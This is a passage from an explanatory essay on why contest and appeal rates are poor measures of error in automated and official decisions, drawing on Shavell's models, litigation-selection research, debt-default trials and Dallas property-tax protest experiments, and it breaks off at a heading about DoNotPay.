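Suppose a council's software sends out charges of £200, and reviewers cancel 90% of the contested charges that are wrong and 20% of those that are right. Then *Rc* is £180 and *Rn* is £40, so if contesting costs £60, only people who were wrongly charged will contest. If 100 of 1,000 charges are wrong, those 100 people contest and 90 of them win. The contest rate is 10%, the same as the error rate, and there are no silent errors.

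If contesting costs only £20, everyone contests. Reviewers then cancel 90 wrong charges and 180 correct ones, so wrong outcomes rise from 100 to 190. Shavell's remedy is to add a fee *f* such that *Rc* > *c* + *f* > *Rn*, which here means any fee between £20 and £160. If contesting costs £200, nobody contests. A subsidy of between £20 and £160, such as free advice, would then lead only the wronged to contest.

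The early-payment discount on an English parking charge works like Shavell's fee. For a £70 charge with the same chances of winning, *Rc* is £63 and *Rn* is £14. Without the discount, a motorist who values the effort of contesting at £10 would contest even a correct charge. Losing a £35 discount raises the cost of contesting to £45, so the motorist contests only a wrong charge. But for someone who values the effort at £30, the total is £65, and they will pay a charge they know to be wrong.

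Authorities rarely have the information they need to set a fee well. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, concluded that doing so faces substantial obstacles in practice. Appellants also don't pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they are tempted to appeal too often. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. If only the wronged appealed and courts were good at recognising errors, most appeals would succeed, so at least one of those conditions does not hold there.

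The model also requires people to know whether the decision was wrong. Suppose the £200 charge arrives with no explanation, and the recipient knows only that 10% of charges are wrong. The expected gain from contesting is then 0.1 × £180 + 0.9 × £40 = £54, whether or not the charge is right. Everyone contests if it costs less than £54, and nobody does if it costs more. Neither result separates right decisions from wrong ones. This is a practical argument for the explanations that the EU's Court of Justice now requires from credit agencies.

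### When the cost differs from person to person

So far, contesting has cost everyone the same. Now suppose the software charges two groups of 1,000 people and is wrong 10% of the time in both. Contesting costs £60 in the first group and £200 in the second, whose members perhaps work shifts or read the language poorly. The first group's contest rate is 10% and the second's is zero. An official who used contest rates to measure errors would conclude that the software makes none in the second group.

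A subsidy for everyone does not solve this. It must exceed £20 to get the wronged people in the high-cost group to contest, but any subsidy above £20 also makes contesting worthwhile for everyone in the low-cost group, wronged or not. In general, a single fee or subsidy can get all the wronged people, and no one else, to contest only if the gap between the highest and lowest cost is smaller than *Rc* − *Rn*, and here both are £140. The authority would have to help the two groups differently, which requires knowing who is in each.

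The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let *e* be the error rate, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose cost of contesting is below *x*. A person with a wrong decision contests if their cost is below *Rc*, which is true of a share *F*(*Rc*). A person with a right decision contests if their cost is below *Rn*, which is true of a share *F*(*Rn*). Weighting the two by how common they are gives

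contest rate = *e* *F*(*Rc*) + (1 − *e*) *F*(*Rn*).

The authority observes only the left-hand side. Many combinations of *e* and *F* produce the same number, as four invented cases with the £200 charge illustrate:

| Error rate | Share who would contest a wrong charge | Share who would contest a right charge | Contest rate | Overturn rate | Silent errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 0 |
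| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 90% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% | 90% | 50 |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 90% | 450 |

The overturn rate distinguishes the software that makes no errors from the other three, because everyone who contests its charges was charged correctly. It does not distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 50%. Even if the authority knew exactly how reliable its reviewers were, it would have two equations, for the contest rate and the overturn rate, and three unknowns: *e*, *F*(*Rc*) and *F*(*Rn*). It could calculate *e* × *F*(*Rc*), but not *e* or *F*(*Rc*) separately.

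A change in the contest rate over time is just as ambiguous. If contests double, the software may have become worse, or objecting may have become easier. Cheap drafting tools can make it easier to object, and *F*(*Rn*) may then rise along with *F*(*Rc*). This is consistent with *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue without a lawyer in US federal courts, which found that courts dismissed complaints flagged as AI-written more often than others.

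The formula also assumes that wronged people face the same spread of costs as everyone else, which may not be true. If software makes more mistakes about people with unusual names or irregular incomes, and those people also find it harder to object, the contest rate will understate the problem further.

Who contests depends on how much the cost of contesting varies between people, as well as on its average. Suppose contesting costs everyone in one town £200, while in another it costs half the people £30 and the other half £370, which gives the same average. Nobody contests in the first town, but in the second the people who face the £30 cost contest every charge, right or wrong, so the contest rate is 50% and the overturn rate is 27%.

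Eisenberg and Farber (1996), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, built a model of lawsuits on this idea. They assumed that individuals differ more than companies in how much they dislike going to court, since a company loses money if it lets a like or dislike of litigation decide whether it sues. The individuals who sue would then include more people who mind going to court unusually little and are willing to bring weak cases. In a sample of 218,120 federal civil cases filed between 1986 and 1994, individual plaintiffs won 61% of the cases with a recorded winner, and corporate plaintiffs won 84%.

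That fits the model but only weakly supports it. The records named no winner in about three-quarters of the cases that ended without a trial verdict, and companies bring different kinds of cases, including foreclosures, in which plaintiffs won 99% of the time. Eisenberg and Farber also cite research in which fewer than 10% of the victims of medical malpractice and defective products took any legal action. On those figures, most people with a real grievance are above the threshold and stay silent.

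### Whether anyone reads the decision

Before they can object, people have to look at the decision closely enough to notice a mistake, and looking takes time. Someone who knows only how often such decisions are wrong will check one if

error rate × loss × chance of winning > cost of looking.

If 1% of bills are wrong, a mistake costs £50 and the chance of getting the money back is 0.9, checking a bill is worth 0.01 × £50 × 0.9 = 45p. At £12 an hour, that covers a little over two minutes of a person's time. If contesting a mistake costs £15, the value of checking falls to 0.01 × (£50 × 0.9 − £15) = 30p. Many people will therefore reasonably pay without checking the bill.

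As a result, better software can leave just as many errors uncorrected. Suppose checking a bill costs £1 and a firm sends a million bills. With an error rate of 10%, checking is worth £3, so everyone checks. Customers find all 100,000 errors and reviewers correct 90% of them, leaving 10,000. The firm then improves its software until only 1% of the bills are wrong. Checking is now worth 30p, so nobody checks, and all 10,000 errors stand. The improvement does save people a lot of reading and paperwork.

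Readers also cannot keep the error rate very low, because in this example checking is worthwhile only when more than 3.3% of the bills are wrong. A firm that profits from overcharging could therefore overcharge 3% of its customers indefinitely without giving any of them a good reason to check. The calculation is different for someone who checks on behalf of many people, such as a consumer group whose members all receive the same kind of bill, and it would change for everyone if software could read bills for almost nothing.

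### What reviewers conclude from an objection

Edward Schwartz (1995), not the Schwartz of the fire-alarm paper, objected in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* that Shavell had treated judges as automatons. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, then an appeal is itself proof of an error, and a judge who understands this should reverse every case without reading it. But then every appeal succeeds. In the £200 example, *Rn* rises from £40 to £200, everyone with a cost of £60 contests, and an objection is no longer evidence of an error. Schwartz argued that this destroys the separation between wrong and correct decisions, and he doubted that the game between judges and appellants has any stable outcome.

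Shavell had anticipated part of this and proposed that procedural rules forbid judges to consider the fact that a party appealed. Schwartz replied that the rule is "not subgame perfect", meaning that a judge who wants the right result would have a reason to break it once the appeal arrived. Shavell responded by pointing to how judges actually behave. The civil procedure teachers he asked agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps a reversible error, for an appeal judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for the judgment.

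Schwartz also complained that Shavell let losers choose whether to appeal but took the cases reaching the trial court as given. If plaintiffs, too, sued only when they were in the right, a trial judge could draw the same inference, and appeals would add less. Shavell answered that a trial judge who always found for the plaintiff could still get the amount of damages wrong.

Schwartz seems to have found a real flaw but overstated the damage. Suppose that 90% of wrong charges and 20% of correct ones look wrong to a reviewer, and that reviewers want to be right as often as possible. In one stable outcome, all the wronged contest, about 1.4% of people with correct charges do too, and reviewers cancel one in eight of the contested charges that look fine. The outcome is stable because neither the reviewers nor anyone charged can do better by behaving differently. The wronged still bring most of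 the contests. Out of 1,000 charges, about 13 end with the wrong result, compared with 10 if reviewers look only at the file and 100 if there is no review.

Schwartz's point may matter more for software that reviews objections than for judges. If a company trains the software only on past contests, most of which succeeded, it can learn to favour reversal for reasons unrelated to the file it is reviewing. If most past contests failed, it can learn to favour upholding the original decision. Judges have a professional norm against this kind of reasoning, but developers have to design that norm into a trained model.

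### Which disputes reach a judgment

Many contests end before an independent reviewer decides them. A council cancels an obviously wrong charge as soon as the owner writes in, and a benefit claimant gives up after reconsideration. The tribunal hears only the remaining cases, so its overturn rate depends on which cases those are.

The classic account of this is by Priest and Klein (1982), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, which they published as a journal article in 1984. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out how the model works. Each case has a true position on a line, such as how careless a driver was, and the law draws a point on that line beyond which the defendant is liable. Each side estimates the position with some error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. The two sides go to trial if

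*Pp* − *Pd* > (*C* − *S*)/*J*.

Here *Pp* and *Pd* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is their combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of a settlement, and *J* is the amount at stake. If the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant, no settlement will be acceptable to both.

Such disagreements arise mostly in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the legal line and the defendant's is one standard deviation below it. The plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees a 16% chance, a gap of 34 points. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower, the chances are about 2% and 0.1%. If a trial costs more than a settlement by 20% of the stake, only the close case goes to court. Priest and Klein concluded that as the parties' estimates become more accurate, plaintiffs will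 win about half of the tried cases, regardless of the legal standard or the strength of the underlying claims.

Klerman and Lee consider it well established that tried cases are not a random sample, but they consider the prediction of 50% much weaker. They cite a study of American malpractice claims by Studdert and Mello, in which experts reviewed files from both settled and tried cases. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Klerman's research on private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England found the reverse. Juries considered 82% of the defendants in litigated cases guilty, but only 37% of those who had settled. So it is not safe to assume that cases reaching a judgment are stronger or weaker than the rest.

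Researchers agree less on what can still be inferred from a win rate. Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate is possible if one side knows more than the other, and Gelbach (2016) found that this also holds under the trial condition that Priest and Klein used. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) answers the more pessimistic readings by arguing that selection is only partial, so a change in the win rate can still be evidence of a change in the law. That seems fair for a single court over a short period, if nothing else about who sues has changed. It helps an outsider much less in judging the decisions that nobody took to court. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) notes that researchers have had to infer even the chance of winning, which is central to these models, from trial rates and win rates.

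Suppose a benefits department makes 1,000 decisions and claimants contest 100. The department reverses 60 on reconsideration, 30 claimants give up, and the remaining ten go to a tribunal, where five win. A second department also makes 1,000 decisions, but claimants contest only 20. It reverses two, eight claimants give up, and ten go to the tribunal, where five win. Both departments have a tribunal overturn rate of 50%, but that rate covers only the disputes that neither side dropped. Including reconsideration, 65 of the first department's decisions were reversed, compared with seven of the second's.

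### How the threat of a contest changes the decision

The right to object can benefit people who never use it, if it makes the decider more careful. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, modelled an official who wants to depart from the correct decision for private reasons, and two opposing parties who can each appeal at a cost *c*. An appeal restores the correct decision, so a party appeals if the departure costs them more than *c*. The official foresees this and departs only as far as possible without prompting an appeal. If the correct award is £1,000 and an appeal costs £60, the official can choose any award from £940 to £1,060.

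In this basic version nobody ever appeals, yet the official's decision always differs from the correct one, by up to £60. An outsider who saw no complaints couldn't tell whether the decisions were nearly perfect, £60 too low in every case, or somewhere in between. If a company's software settles a million claims for £60 too little each, the company keeps £60 million and gives nobody a reason to object.

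Several of Shavell's extensions match features of the designs described earlier:

- If only one party can appeal, as with American Social Security benefits, the threat works in one direction. Nobody contests an award that is too generous.
- If there are several levels of appeal, the decision can drift from what the top court would want by as much as the costs of all the levels added together. A British benefit claimant who faces £60 of trouble for reconsideration and £100 for the tribunal may therefore receive up to £160 less than they should.
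- If the official does not know each person's cost, some appeals do occur. The chance of one is the share of people whose cost is below the size of the departure, which is the same *F* as before, and a higher penalty for reversals then brings decisions closer to the correct one.
- If the reviewer has the same preferences as the first decider, appeals are worthless. A company that sends objections back to the model that made the decision, with the same instructions, comes close to this.

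Shavell also compared appeals with random monitoring, or auditing. Monitoring costs money even when every decision is right, whereas in the basic model the threat of an appeal alone disciplines the official and costs nothing. This formalizes McCubbins and Schwartz's argument for fire alarms. But monitoring with a large enough penalty makes the official choose exactly the correct decision, even where nobody would bother to appeal, and in Shavell's analysis either system can be better. The advantage of appeals depends on people knowing when a decision is wrong and being able to afford to object, and both are doubtful for many automated decisions.

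The threat of an appeal can also make decisions worse. Hübert's *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (2019) models a judge who favours neither side, gains *δ* if the case ends correctly and loses *k* if a higher court reverses the judgment. The losing party chooses how hard to look for an error. Their best effort equals the probability that the judgment is wrong divided by their cost of effort, so, like people reading their bills, they look harder when errors are more likely and less hard when looking costs more. With Hübert's illustrative costs of 1.1 for the richer party and 2 for the poorer one, the loser of an evenly balanced case finds an existing error with a probability of 45% if they are the richer party and 25% if they are the poorer one.

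If *k* is greater than *δ*, the judge leans towards the richer party in doubtful cases, because ruling against someone who can mount a good appeal is more likely to end in a reversal. If *k* is smaller than *δ*, the judge leans the other way and counts on the richer party to find any mistake. The judge may also put less work into the case, since the loser will do some of the checking. In Hübert's example, a judge who minds a reversal six times as much as they value a correct result needs to be about 56% sure before ruling for a poorer plaintiff, while a judge who doesn't mind reversals at all needs to be only 30% sure.

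A company can build the first of these biases into its software without intending to, for example by rewarding its engineers for reducing the number of successful objections, or by training its model to avoid decisions like those people have contested. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 people each receive 100 wrong charges, and contesting costs £60 in the first group and £200 in the second. Only the wronged people in the first group contest. If a new version of the software makes 50 fewer errors in the first group and 50 more in the second, the overall contest rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the number of wrong charges is still 200.

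## Who objects, and what makes them more likely to

A contest rate depends on how often decisions are wrong and on how hard it is for people to object, and an authority cannot separate the two using only its own files. Researchers can separate them by leaving the decisions unchanged and making it easier for some people, picked at random, to object. Errors are then about equally common in both groups, so a gap between their contest rates must come from the help. American researchers have run such trials on consumer debt lawsuits and on home valuations for property tax, which people can either accept or contest.

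### Debt suits that nobody answers

When a company sues someone in the United States over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't take part, the company generally wins automatically. The Practice's *Drawn to Action* (2017), an article from Harvard Law School, cites a 2010 Federal Trade Commission report that put non-participation in debt suits at upwards of 95%. Some judges have not found such figures troubling, reasoning that most defendants owe the money and know it. But companies buy and sell old debts, which can make it hard to establish who owes what. A company that expects no opposition also has little reason to gather evidence, so a low contest rate may lead to more wrong claims.

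The Volunteer Lawyers Project offered free lawyers outside the courtrooms where the Boston Municipal Court heard debt cases, but the lawyers outnumbered their clients three to one. The price of a lawyer therefore could not explain why defendants did not respond. The project took the problem to a research group at Harvard. *The Problem of Default, Part I* (Greiner and Matthews, 2015) reports a randomised trial on the court's debt cases.

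One group of defendants received nothing. The second received a letter from the legal aid provider, three copies of a tick-box answer form, envelopes addressed to the court and to the company's lawyer, a map to the courthouse and a sticky note for the calendar. The third received a postcard on which a cartoon figure promised that help was on the way, then the same package with stamps on the envelopes.

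Both mailings roughly doubled the share of defendants who filed an answer and the share who came to the first hearing. Greiner and Matthews found no difference between the two versions. The mailings did not change anyone's debt, but about half of the people who took part after receiving one would otherwise have lost by default. Still, if only 5% of defendants normally take part, doubling that share leaves 90% who do not.

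The Harvard group had interviewed defendants before designing the package. Most of those who stayed away were overwhelmed, misinformed or confused by the process, and some thought they had already paid. Greiner, Jimenez and Lupica suggest in *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers* that a lawsuit over a debt causes shame, guilt and anxiety, which make it harder to act on good information. To counter this, the Boston package included lines such as "You can do this!" and a calm-looking cartoon character. Since both mailings had the cartoons and the forms, the trial can't show which of them worked. The forms would be the simpler explanation, because a defendant who has never seen an answer to a lawsuit doesn't know what one looks like.

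### A fee for answering

According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Paperwork Prevents Consumers From Participating in Lawsuits* (2026), a defendant in a California debt case must pay at least $225 to file an answer, and there is no single form for it. Anyone who can't afford the fee can apply for a waiver, though the application may require details of household income, bank accounts, cars and other property. Only about 5.5% of defendants file an answer, and 2.3% have a lawyer. Of the cases without an answer, 56% end in a default judgment, which is about 53% of all debt cases.

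The fee is the same however small the debt. Ignoring time spent on paperwork, a defendant who doesn't expect to get the fee back needs a 75% chance of winning to make contesting a $300 debt worthwhile, but only a 7.5% chance for a $3,000 debt. In Shavell's model, a fee is desirable when it keeps out people if the decisions against them were right, but this fee keeps out people sued over small debts, including those who owe nothing.

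Four states let defendants in all debt cases come to court without filing a written answer. January Advisors, a data science firm, used cases from Minnesota and from Marion County, Indiana, to project that 5,000 to 12,400 more Californians would come to court if California did the same. In Minnesota and Marion County, the company that sues can choose between a court that requires an answer and one that does not. This is weaker evidence than the Boston trial, because the company's choice may depend on the type of case, and the firm could adjust only for what the records contained.

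Whether these people would gain from coming is less certain than how many would come. The best evidence that they would is Raba and Jimenez's study of 2.2 million court records from 16 California counties. Its abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Raba and Jimenez's important study*, reports that 90% of cases end without the defendant's participation and that defendants who take part get better outcomes. According to The Practice, a defendant who turns up and asks for proof has a very good chance of winning. But *Junk Justice*, Holland's study of 4,400 lawsuits by companies that buy old debts, found that people who gave notice that they would defend themselves without a lawyer fared poorly, both in court and in settlements.

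These findings can all be true. People who take part without any prompting probably have better cases than those who don't, so the California records probably overstate how much participation helps. In Holland's sample 98% of consumers had no lawyer, and a person who contests a claim without knowing that the company has to prove it may end up agreeing to pay. Pew Charitable Trusts examined 400 cases from Missouri and Connecticut that ended in agreements and found that more than 40% of defendants in each state had negotiated a lower principal, usually by 20% or more. But six people in the Connecticut sample agreed to payment plans although they lived on fixed incomes that the law probably protects from collection.

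### People who never get as far as deciding

Many people never get to consider whether contesting is worth it. In Philadelphia, about half of the cases that third-party debt collectors bring to the Municipal Court end in default, according to Temple Law's *New report identifies practical steps courts can take to reduce default judgments* (2023). *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases* (Karbeling and Hemmons, 2023) found that the most common reason people gave for missing their hearings was that nobody had properly notified them. Court rules sometimes allow a process server to hand the papers to someone other than the defendant, and the server's sworn statement often omits that person's name and relationship to the defendant. Other people said the company suing them had told them they need not attend, and then won by default when they stayed home.

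These reasons come from people who were asking the court to reopen their cases, and "I never got the letter" is a better argument for that than "I was too scared to open it". So the figures probably overstate how often notice failed and understate how often fear kept people from responding. Trials of new notices avoid this bias because they measure what people do.

New York City introduced a clearer summons form in stages during 2016, with the instruction to appear and the location in bold. Missed court appearances fell by 13.2%, according to The Regulatory Review's *Would You Remember Your Court Date?* (2021). Appearing in court is not the same as objecting, and people may have more reason to obey a summons than to dispute a bill. But the people who came because the form was clearer would otherwise have missed court without choosing to. In Texas, 62% of debt cases filed between 2017 and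 2021 ended in default. Texas Appleseed's *Plain Language Debt Collection Letter Packet Enhances Defendant Knowledge, Engagement* (2023) proposes that courts send defendants a plain-language packet, which the organisation found would improve their understanding of the case.

Silence matters more when the authority treats it as an admission. The IRS conducts most audits by letter for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, and disallows the credit if the claimant does not send the requested documents. A count of disallowed credits therefore does not distinguish claimants who moved and missed the letter from those who were never entitled to the money. Software trained on these records would learn to treat people who miss letters as people who make false claims.

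Some social media users who did not appeal the removal of a post expected no answer. Lyons and colleagues report that they had some grounds for this, as users who had appealed complained that the platforms gave no instructions, did not reply or resolve the matter, and offered no access to a human. In the model's terms, the users who expected no answer saw a low *Rc*, the expected gain from contesting a wrong decision. A platform can lower that gain simply by ignoring appeals.

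### A letter to homeowners in Dallas

The most precise measurements come from Dallas County, Texas. Its appraisal district estimates the market value of every home each year with statistical models, and the estimate determines the property tax unless the owner protests within about a month. A protest is free, takes a simple online form and can't increase the tax, but five in six owners did not protest in 2020. That year, 8.4% of owners filed their own protest and another 8.4% used an agent. Roughly 70% of the owners who filed their own protest won a reduction, which saved them $485 on average in the first year.

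Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020), in *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, measured how the amount of tax at stake affects whether homeowners protest the county's estimate of their home's value. Texas limits the yearly increase in the taxable value of a person's main home to 10%. If the county's estimate is above that limit, lowering it to the limit saves the owner nothing. Owners of otherwise similar homes just above and just below the limit therefore have different financial incentives to protest. For a home $10,000 above the limit, the limit reduced the tax at stake by $209 and the protest rate by about 4.5 percentage points, or 2.14 points for every $100. Homes not covered by the limit showed no such change at the same point.

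The researchers then ran a trial on 78,462 households, of which 50,394 received a letter. The basic letter explained how to protest by mail or online and linked to a step-by-step guide. The fuller letter added an argument the owner could copy onto the form, giving the address and price of a similar house nearby that had recently sold for less than the county's estimate of the owner's home.

Among households that got no letter, 8.67% protested. The basic letter raised that rate by 1.8 percentage points and the fuller letter by 3.5. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the letters never arrived or stayed unopened, so the effect among people who read the fuller letter would be about 5 points, a 57% increase over the rate among households that got no letter.

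The results don't fit well with the idea that the letters worked only as reminders. The basic letter worked about as well on owners who had received the county's official notice a few days before as on those who had not. Among owners who protested online, about 18% of those who had received the fuller letter entered almost exactly the house value it suggested, compared with 3% of those without a letter who happened to enter the same figure.

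The most important result for oversight is that protests prompted by the fuller letter succeeded almost as often as protests by owners who received no letter, about 75% compared with 78%. If the silent owners had kept quiet because their valuations were right, the letter would have drawn out weak cases.

This result has two limits. The researchers included only homes for which they could find a similar house that had sold for 5% to 20% less than the county's estimate, so every owner in the trial had evidence to support a protest. A successful protest also does not prove an error, because market values are uncertain and the county settles many protests informally. Nathan and colleagues describe owners as presenting a data point rather than correcting an obvious mistake. The trial establishes that many owners who did not protest could have won a reduction, but not that their valuations were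 wrong.

The letter raised the protest rate by 5 points, as much as about $232 in extra savings would have. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on the cost of contesting, because owners who got the letter still had to file the form and follow up. As a check, they found an agent who charged a flat $139 to protest for homes worth less than $200,000 and $305 for homes worth between $200,000 and $500,000. The $232 estimate assumes that owners persuaded by the letter respond to money in the same way as owners near the 10% limit, which nobody has tested.

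Owners who protested saved $338 on average, counting those whose protests failed. Because protesting costs $232 or more, staying silent is reasonable for many owners, even ones who suspect the estimate is too high.

Later trials in the same line of research also found that expected savings matter and that social comparison mostly doesn't. In *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) told some households the appeal rate among the richest 1%. These households came to see the system as more unfair but were no more likely to appeal. Learning how many comparable households appealed had no effect either. But people who learned that appeals saved an average of $300, more than they had expected, became about 9% more likely to file one, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) report a trial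 in which an AI chatbot raised appeal rates by 9.1 percentage points, though by less among disadvantaged households.

### Wealth, ethnicity and the money at stake

In Dallas County, 42% of owners of homes worth more than $500,000 protested their appraisals in 2020, compared with 8.9% of owners of homes worth less than $100,000. Richer owners have more to gain from protesting, so this gap doesn't prove that poorer people find it harder to object.

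A rough calculation from the same study estimates how much of the wealth gap in protest rates could come from differences in savings. The average tax rate is about 2% of a home's value, and a successful protest saves about 8.2% of the bill, or $165 a year for a $100,000 home and $824 for a $500,000 home. If the protest rate rises 2.14 percentage points for every $100 saved, that difference would produce a gap of 14 points. Between a $100,000 home and a $1 million home, the predicted gap is 32 points, close to the observed 33. The calculation extrapolates from small differences in tax to very large ones, so it isn't conclusive. But it does mean that the wealth gap alone is poor evidence that the burden of protesting is unequal.

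Gaps between people with the same tax bill are better evidence. Among owners who owed the same amount, Hispanic households were 3.6 percentage points less likely than white households to protest themselves, and owners aged 40 or younger were 5.2 points more likely to than those aged 65 or over. Both gaps are large relative to the average rate of 8.4%. Using the same conversion from savings to protest rates, closing the first gap would take about $169 in extra savings, and closing the second would take $244. Older owners were also more likely to protest by post and less likely to protest online, so if a county moved the whole process to a website, fewer of them would probably protest.

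Black and Hispanic homeowners in the United States object to their property valuations less often than white homeowners, even though they have more reason to. Research by Avenancio-León and Howard, cited in *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), found that their homes are valued higher relative to market price than those of white homeowners in the same jurisdiction. In *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024) concluded from a survey experiment with Indiana homeowners that both a lack of information and perceived discrimination contribute to the gap in objections. A clearer form helps with the lack of information, but it does little for owners who expect the assessor to treat them unfairly.

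### Agents who are paid only if they win

Someone who finds objecting too much trouble can pay an agent to do it. Agents file half of the property tax protests in Dallas County, and they charge a flat fee, a share of the savings as high as 50%, or a mix of the two. If the agent takes only a share, the owner risks no money. Agents are willing to handle the paperwork because the same method works for hundreds of houses.

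This arrangement, which Europeans often call "no cure, no pay", does not help everyone equally. On the figures above, half of the savings is about $412 a year on a $500,000 home but $82 on a $100,000 home, so agents have good reason to look for clients in expensive areas. In the Netherlands, councils contribute to the representative's costs when an owner wins a dispute over a property valuation, so firms can take cases without charging the owner. Since January 2024, Dutch law has cut that contribution, generally to a quarter of the normal rate. This makes small disputes less attractive to firms but does not make valuations more accurate.

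Agents also weaken the link between an objection and the decision it concerns. Texas agents offer long-term contracts under which they protest every year, and the owner has to file a form to remove them. Of the owners who protested through an agent in 2019, 63% did so again in 2020, compared with 29% of those who protested themselves. Many of these owners signed up before the county had published that year's estimate, so the county learns very little from their protests about whether its model overvalued the house.

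Organisations can contest the method itself, which agents can't. Houston's school district used a statistical model of pupils' progress to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company that designed the model kept its workings secret, so a single teacher with a low score would have struggled even to know whether it was wrong. Lyons and colleagues recount that twelve teachers and their union won in court by arguing that they lacked the information to challenge the results meaningfully.

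### Objections to the tax rather than the valuation

Some people contest a correct decision because they dislike the policy behind it. In a survey of the Dallas households, 55.9% of those who explained their plans mentioned that their taxes were too high, although the form asks about the value of the home. County officials in Texas told the researchers that owners use the vagueness of valuations as an excuse to complain about their tax bill.

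Nathan and colleagues tested this by adding the county's average tax rate to some of the letters, picked at random. People who learned that others paid more than they had thought were less likely to protest. The researchers estimate that raising someone's idea of the average rate by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2.0% to 2.1%, lowers the chance of a protest by 3.9 percentage points. This estimate deserves some caution because it comes from the 1,888 households that answered a survey, half of which protested, and the researchers scaled it up to allow for people who did not fully believe the information. Across all 50,394 households that received a letter, the same difference in the tax rate lowered the protest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

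*Paying Your Fair Share* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner) reports that people are less likely to appeal their property taxes when they think the average tax rate is higher. The evidence for the direction of this effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. *Where Do My Tax Dollars Go?* (Giaccobasso, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) found that appeals also depend on how people think the government spends the money, particularly on schools. Appeals could therefore rise after an unpopular budget even if valuations are as accurate as before.

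Party affiliation seems to matter much less. In Dallas County, 22% of Republican households and 13% of Democratic ones protested in 2020, but Republicans tend to own more expensive homes. Among homes worth $200,000 to $300,000, the rates were 14.2% for Republicans and 13.5% for Democrats.

### Do people object more when the decision is wrong?

Some evidence suggests that people have some idea of their chances and are more likely to object when those chances are better. *Case Characteristics and Defendant Tenant Default in a Housing Court*, a 2006 journal article, examined 677 cases against tenants. Tenants were less likely to default when the landlord accused them of breaking the lease, which is easier to dispute than a claim of unpaid rent. But default rates were highest in the areas with the greatest concentration of poverty, so the tenants' circumstances mattered too.

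The share of people who respond can also change quickly with circumstances. In New York City, tenants left 50% of non-payment cases unanswered between 2016 and 2019 and almost 65% in 2021, according to NLIHC, an American housing organisation. In the rest of the state, the share was 60% before the pandemic and then fell. Landlords' claims are unlikely to have become much more accurate in the city and less accurate elsewhere in the state, so closed courthouses and emergency eviction rules are more plausible reasons for these changes.

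Dallas owners, too, respond to the valuation to some extent. Their protest rate varies with the gap between the county's figure and an independent estimate from the property website Redfin, as one would expect if people notice when a valuation is out of line. But some owners protested even though the county had valued their homes below Redfin's estimate. Either they knew something about the house that was missing from both models, or they were objecting to the tax bill rather than the valuation.

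Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, is the best example of error and cost having opposite effects on who appeals. Before 2021, its valuation method overvalued cheaper homes in Chicago relative to expensive ones. Liu found in the county's records that owners of more expensive homes are more likely to appeal, although the errors gave owners of cheaper homes more reason to. When owners of more expensive homes do appeal, they are also more likely to win and to get a larger reduction. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because Liu ranked homes by the county's own valuation and an overvalued home moves up that ranking, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

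The results by ethnicity are more mixed. Homeowners in neighbourhoods with a higher minority share are less likely to appeal and less likely to have a professional represent them, but those who do appeal get somewhat larger reductions. This suggests that people respond to large, visible errors even where objecting is hard, but it doesn't suggest that the homes of those who didn't appeal were valued correctly. If contesting costs $60 in one neighbourhood and $200 in another, a $150 mistake is worth contesting only in the first. Appeals in the second will be rarer and their average reduction larger, even if the county makes the same mistakes in both.

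In 2021 the county revalued Chicago with a machine-learning model and better data on location, which removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes. In Liu's example, the tax on a $200,000 home fell by about $660 a year relative to a home worth $543,000. The improvement was almost identical whether Liu measured it before appeals, after appeals to the assessor or after the final review board. So appeals neither produced nor undid the correction, which also reached owners who would never have appealed.

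None of these researchers varied the errors at random, and it is hard to see how they could without deliberately sending out wrong tax bills. The evidence that errors drive objections therefore rests on correlations, such as the one with Redfin's estimates. The evidence that the effort of contesting deters people comes from trials, in which help with the paperwork alone raised the contest rate by more than half in Dallas and doubled it in Boston. Knowing about an error makes an objection more likely, but in Cook County it was not enough to offset the differences in money and help, so an auditor who chose neighbourhoods by their appeal rates would have started with the expensive ones.

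## Objections written by software

In the Boston and Dallas trials, people received a form and an address by post and, in Dallas, an argument to copy. A chatbot can give the same help with almost any decision, and it can also write the whole objection.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, divide the effort of dealing with an authority into learning costs, such as finding out the rules; compliance costs, such as writing letters and meeting deadlines; and psychological costs, such as explaining the same problem to one official after another. AI could reduce all three, but so far it has mostly made writing easier. They attribute 87% of the 84 surges in demand they collected to people using a language model to produce legal-sounding text and doing the rest by hand.

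Giving the software the background to a case has become easier. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026) reproduces, in Ukrainian, remarks Schmitz made to TechCrunch. He said that users once had to paste it in piece by piece, but can now photograph a letter and get a fairly good answer at the first attempt. This doesn't help people who never open the letter, and it doesn't remove the risk of a worse result.

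### DoNotPay

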